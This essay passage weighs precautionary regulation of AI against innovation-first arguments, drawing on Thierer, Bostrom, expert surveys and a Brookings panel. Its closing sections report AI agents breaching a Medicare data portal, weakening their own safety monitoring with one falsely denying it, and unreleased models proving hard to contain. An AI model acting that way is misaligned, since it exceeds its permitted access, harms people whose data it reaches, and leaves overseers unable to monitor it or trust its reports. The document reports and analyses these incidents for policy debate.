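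Precaution can also cause deaths by delaying remedies, as Wildavsky argued and Thierer repeats in his 2023 study. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI would help to discover drugs that save 100,000 lives a year and that a rule delays them by two years. The delay would lead to 200,000 deaths. If the rule also cuts the chance that AI kills all eight billion people from 1% to 0.99%, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation and looks worthwhile, but only because of a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, which nobody could measure. If the rule doesn't reduce the risk, it causes the 200,000 deaths without making anyone safer.

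Thierer's most distinctive reply is that the controls could themselves cause a catastrophe. He argues that a worldwide system for tracking computers and research would make highly repressive governments possible, and he quotes an analyst who calls global totalitarianism "its own existential risk". He also worries that enforcing the controls could lead to war. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, proposed that governments be willing to destroy data centers with airstrikes, and a country might well retaliate against such an attack. Thierer tends to describe the AI danger as theoretical, but he writes that the chilling effect of surveillance on research "would be very real".

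Thierer is right to count the dangers of controls on computing, including global tyranny, but he holds them to a lower standard than the dangers of AI. Nobody has shown that the controls would probably lead to global tyranny. If he counts an unlikely tyranny against them, he should also count an unlikely AI catastrophe in their favor. His argument is also much stronger against worldwide surveillance than against safety tests for a few large companies.

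*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) is a more recent defense of innovation by default. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who often discover what they want only when they have to choose. Lawmakers can't collect this knowledge, so early rules turn lawmakers' guesses into law. Dickinson points out that scientists have studied moderate drinking for decades and still can't agree whether it is good for people, so he doubts that legislators can write wise rules for something as new as generative AI. He adds that large technology companies tend to shape regulation in ways that keep out competitors.

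Dickinson would mostly leave AI to courts and to old, general laws. For AI systems that physically injure people, he considers strict liability as one option, under which a company pays for the damage even if nobody proves it was careless. This would encourage companies to be careful, but only up to a point, because a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $500 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

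Thierer's argument about regulators' limited knowledge is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules. It is a less convincing reason to let developers proceed with something that might kill millions, because developers don't know what will happen either. Courts can remedy the harms he discusses at length, such as defamation and deceptive websites, after they occur.

### Published estimates of an AI catastrophe

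Individual experts disagree widely about the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many such estimates have no end date, and some cover only extinction while others also include a permanent loss of control.

In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Visitors to a Harvard event on the subject later answered almost the same question. More recently, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The report defined a catastrophe as the death of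 more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. In its "rapid progress" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Who answered | Harm from AI | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
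| AI experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100, slow AI progress | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100, rapid AI progress | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |

The Harvard figure mostly shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked, since people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. The researchers' mean was 16.2%, far above their median, because some of them gave very high numbers. Tokson wrote that a majority of experts put the risk at 10% or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports a range of 37.8% to 51.4% for that share in the 2023 survey, so "majority" is accurate only at the top of the range.

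Outside the Harvard audience, typical estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from 2% to 10%. That range is far above the seven in ten million that Thierer cites for child abductions but not "highly probable" in the ordinary sense, and his table doesn't classify risks between those levels. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past AI catastrophes, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously, but they don't reliably measure its size.

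As in the example of the two technologies, the likely harm is the smaller one. The fifty deaths in the last row of the table are more likely than not, but they would not be a catastrophe for society. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Thierer fears that controls on AI could lead to repression, but these experts think AI itself could cause it.

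The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) instead compares the risk of catastrophe with the risk people are willing to tolerate, which a probability estimate alone cannot do. With support from the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the 2023 pause, the institute surveyed 111 national security professionals. In its summary of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The sample is small, and the answer doesn't reveal what limit each person had in mind.

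### Evidence on biological weapons

Researchers can test some routes to catastrophe more directly. One fear is that AI will help people without scientific training make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

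This is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not replace laboratory skill. But a trial of this size could miss a small benefit, and it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. Companies have since released much more capable models.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the higher of its two biological risk thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model as reaching the lower threshold, for weapons that are not novel, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

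Both the trial and Anthropic's thresholds concern what people could do with a model's help. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to commit one, whether they can get the materials, and whether anyone stops them. A model could therefore cross the higher threshold while an attack remained unlikely. Thierer has no objection when a company chooses to add safeguards at that point, but a law that required them would not meet his condition of high probability.

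## Can precaution wait until the harm is close?

In Thierer's table, an irreversible harm counts in favor of precaution, while a harm that is distant or has an unclear timeline counts against it. An AI catastrophe would probably be irreversible, but nobody knows when it might happen, so the two conditions conflict. AI-risk advocates give more weight to irreversibility, arguing that people must prevent a harm they could never repair and must start well before it is close.

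### Errors that leave no survivors

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argues that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents because these happened repeatedly and left survivors who could do better next time, but extinction would leave no survivors. Bostrom therefore wants governments to look for new threats in advance, act decisively to prevent them, and accept the moral and economic costs.

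*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes two nuclear tests that illustrate the difference. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first test, in 1945, proved them right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists survived that mistake and could correct it, but if the earlier calculations had wrongly ruled out a runaway reaction, nobody would have survived to correct them.

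In his 2023 study, Thierer quotes Bostrom's argument and replies that it does not automatically make the precautionary principle the right default. He cites Bostrom's own remark that halting technology would require "something close to a cessation of inventive activity everywhere in the world". That isn't realistic, and the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop all invention, but Bostrom does not want that. Right after the remark Thierer quotes, Bostrom writes that it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make bomb material easier to produce. He would also slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Thierer calls these proposals "more measured", but notes that Bostrom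 admits they are hard to carry out. Much of their disagreement is about whether officials can identify the dangerous lines of research early enough.

Bostrom's argument also applies only to the final error. AI systems may fail in many smaller ways first, and people can learn from those failures if they resemble the final one. When a chatbot invents legal cases, engineers learn little about how to control a system that resists being shut down, but they could learn a lot from a weak system that resists shutdown.

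### Lead time and warning time

The objection to waiting depends on two lengths of time. Lead time is how long people need to put a safeguard in place once they decide to act. Warning time is the time between the first convincing sign that a harm is close and the harm itself. If lead time is longer than warning time, a government that waits until the harm is immediate will act too late.

Suppose safety researchers need two years to find a reliable test for dangerous models, legislators need two more to require it, and a new agency needs another year to hire inspectors. The lead time is five years. If this work starts only when convincing signs appear, two years before the catastrophe, the inspectors will be ready three years after it. The government needs to start five years before the catastrophe, but the harm still looks distant then, which counts against acting under the table.

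Congress takes a long time to prepare legislation. At Brookings' September 2023 webinar *Frontier AI Regulation*, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he had needed more than two years of work with interested groups just to produce a sensible bill on facial recognition. Governments can move much faster when they already have the power to act, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. But an emergency order can only stop something, and can't supply a tested way of making it safe.

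An unclear timeline makes delay riskier, although Thierer counts it as a reason to wait. Suppose a harm is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years and a safeguard takes four years to prepare. If work starts today, the safeguard will be ready for the last six of those years. If work starts in three years, it will be ready for only the last three.

Officials should judge whether a harm is "immediate" by comparing the time until it arrives with the time they need to prevent it. By this test, precautions against many distant harms can still wait, as when a danger is fifty years away and a safeguard takes five years to build. Governments can also shorten the lead time without restricting anyone, for instance by funding safety research or drafting emergency rules. Starting early is only useful if people know roughly what to prepare for.

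### Too early to know, too late to change

That last difficulty is half of the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people can't predict a technology's social effects while it is young. By the time they discover the bad effects, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". The dilemma is a problem both for Thierer's timing condition, which risks acting when control is difficult, and for early precaution, which risks acting when knowledge is poor.

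In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer objects that scholars who use the dilemma to argue for early control rarely explain what they would do. When they are specific, he says, they tend to propose new agencies, such as a federal robotics commission, that would make innovators ask permission. He expects people to "muddle through", as they have before. His complaint about vagueness was fairer in 2018 than it is now, because AI-risk advocates have since written detailed bills. Collingridge's own remedy was fairly close to Thierer's, as he wanted people to choose flexible technologies and limit the damage from mistakes so that they could learn quickly.

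Thierer's main reply is that early rules rest on guesses and then prevent the learning that would improve them. His 2023 study cites a claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Even Lieu, who wants regulation, told the Brookings audience that perhaps none of the predicted harms from AI will happen, or that the biggest will be one nobody has thought of. The 2023 pause letter illustrates the problem, because if a permanent rule used its threshold, the power of GPT-4, it would now cover many ordinary models.

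In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines how the dilemma has worked out in practice. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up later. Parson counts this as a success only because the environment withstood the pollution without a sudden or irreversible collapse.

Nuclear power needed precaution from the start because its worst accidents are rare and hard to predict. Engineers built in several layers of protection, and Parson considers the industry's safety record remarkably good. He also thinks the industry may be too cautious, which supports Thierer's point about the hidden harms of precaution. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power plants killed 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone, while Chernobyl will eventually cause about 4,000 early cancer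 deaths. If excessive caution about reactors kept coal plants running, it probably caused deaths.

Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is a better example of early precaution. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that modified organisms could escape and cause a catastrophe. Researchers paused the work while experts assessed the danger, then resumed their experiments under tighter laboratory rules, so the pause didn't end the learning. But it was easier to arrange than a pause on AI would be, because the researchers were a small community that relied on public funding. Parson also admits that the scientists may simply have been lucky.

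Parson concludes that when waiting could bring serious harm, governments may have to control more than they can precisely justify, as long as they can loosen or tighten the rules later. He acknowledges a drawback, which is that this approach would shift power from elected legislators to experts. Thierer's proposal that technology laws expire after about two years would be one way to keep early rules adjustable.

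### Hendrycks and Thierer at Brookings

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Brookings audience that he doubted developers would slow down on their own as the danger got closer. He cited OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit but took on a profit-seeking structure to raise capital. Some employees disliked the change and left to found Anthropic, which put more emphasis on safety. Anthropic then faced the same competition and, in his view, ended up behaving much like OpenAI.

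Hendrycks calls this a collective action problem. Each company would like to be more careful, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to less scrupulous rivals. If he is right, companies may see the warning signs and still not use the time they have. A rule that binds all of them would help, which is an argument against relying on voluntary restraint.

Thierer replied by warning of a "war on computation". As in his 2023 study, he doubted that other countries would cooperate. He said China had 227 of the world's 500 leading supercomputers and the United States had 118. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model more than twice the size of Meta's largest. He doubted that American, British or European rules could restrain developers in the Emirates, though they might restrain Meta, an American company.

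Hendrycks answered that the supercomputer figures presumably counted machines built on ordinary processors. He said American companies dominated the graphics chips that matter for AI, and the US had substantial influence over their supply. He saw the spread of fairly powerful models as a reason to regulate computing power "while we can". This argument applies the Collingridge dilemma to chips, since control is possible now but may not be later. Hendrycks also thought rival countries might cooperate against dangers that would affect all of them, such as biological weapons.

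The moderator had one minute left for Thierer and asked him about transparency, so he never answered the point about chips. He did say that no technology in history had been studied more than AI before its widespread distribution. He contrasted AI with the internet, which had barely come up when he worked on telecommunications policy in 1996. People have long debated AI's dangers, but the debate shortens the lead time only if it produces working safeguards.

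### Registration and outside assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist then directing the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, proposed a more modest step to the same audience. Companies would register their largest models with a national agency and disclose each model's training data, size, known abilities and the tests they had run on it. Hadfield thought the government could do this quickly and decide later whether to require licenses. Lieu doubted that the government would learn much, because so few companies could afford to train such models.

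A rule that only requires companies to report what they are doing isn't precaution in Thierer's sense, because nobody has to wait for approval. But Hadfield said her registration requirement was "not just an information gathering". Nobody could sell or use an unregistered model, and the agency could make registration depend on keeping the model away from certain users or countries. Registration would be a license if the agency could refuse it, but would resemble registering a corporation if the agency had to accept everyone who filed the right forms.

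Thierer told the panel, "I'm all right with certain types of registration", and he also accepted some transparency, provided it protected trade secrets and security. His conditions don't specify how much evidence a reporting rule needs. Such a rule should need less evidence than a ban, because it burdens companies less and leaves them free to innovate. It would also help officials find out whether a harm is probable or close, which is hard if only the companies have the evidence. Thierer would still have reason to worry about what would follow registration, since Hadfield openly hoped it would be the "seed crystal" for a larger agency.

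In autumn 2026, two companies began giving outside evaluators inside access, though no law required it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

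People inside a company can probably learn more than an agency could from a form. The arrangement is also the kind of voluntary measure Thierer prefers. But the companies negotiated the terms themselves, and it doesn't cover rivals that refuse to take part. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal authority. The power to delay publication matters especially here, because a late warning leaves less time to act.

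### The release of an open-weight model

Releasing an open model's trained parameters (its weights) is irreversible, even if no harm follows for years. Suppose a developer publishes a model in January, and by December criminals have worked out how to use it to attack hospitals. In January the harm was neither immediate nor certain, so Thierer's table would have given little support for precaution, even though that was the last chance to keep the model away from the criminals.

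Lieu pointed out that a company can respond when people trick a closed model, because it still controls the model. Users of an open model such as Meta's Llama 2 could remove the safeguards much more easily. He hadn't decided whether governments should allow such releases.

Openness also helps people find faults. Hadfield complained that university researchers could no longer reproduce or test the leading systems in their own laboratories. Open models partly solve this problem. Anton Korinek, the economist who moderated the event, said that researchers had used Llama to discover how to break the safeguards of better-protected models. Their discovery let the companies repair the closed models, but it also gave attackers a way to break them. When a developer fixes a fault in an open model, people can keep using the old copies.

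A country that restricts open models may also gain little if others don't. In R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), Mark Dalton says American policymakers' nervousness about open models was understandable after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but he argues that this fear is ceding ground to China. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open model was about six months behind. An American ban would therefore do little about abilities that Chinese open models already have. These gaps also suggest that a dangerous ability could spread from closed models to open ones within months, much faster than Congress usually passes a law.

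The case for precaution is strongest when a model would give the public a dangerous ability that no other open model has. A developer could first give the parameters to a few hundred outside researchers under contract, fix the problems they find, and then decide whether to publish. This would preserve much of the learning from a public release while limiting the number of copies that could leak. It would delay useful products, and a researcher might still leak the model, but a delay of a few months is easier to reverse than a release.

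### Warnings from 2026

Some forecasters now think very little time is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. The update gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

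These are forecasts of capability, and a very capable system need not cause a catastrophe. The size of the revision also shows how uncertain the timing is. But if the forecasts are even roughly right, a government that needs several years to prepare has already waited too long. New legislation would also be less useful unless legislators moved unusually fast. Measures already available, such as outside assessors and existing legal powers, would matter more.

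OpenAI's recent incidents give some support to trial and error. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. People survived these errors, found them and could learn from them, much as Thierer would hope.

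But most of the cases dated from May or June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in one of them, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". People outside a company can't learn from an error until they know about it, so a rule requiring prompt reporting would make trial and error work better.

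Four days after the nineteenth case, OpenAI described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless overpersistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases seem to have done little damage, but they are more worrying than a breached website because people need monitoring to notice the agents' other mistakes. Readers also can't tell from the published cases how many incidents OpenAI missed.

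In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report relies on insiders' accounts. It partly supports Thierer, since the companies found the problem before release and said they might slow down.

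It also suggests that precaution at release may come too late. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model that escaped its developer's control could do damage before anyone sold it. A rule that applies only when a company sells a model would not cover one that the company keeps for its own use. Hadfield's registration requirement, as she described it in 2023, would have this gap. But she also suggested that large data centers register and disclose how customers use them, which could alert officials while a company was still training a model.
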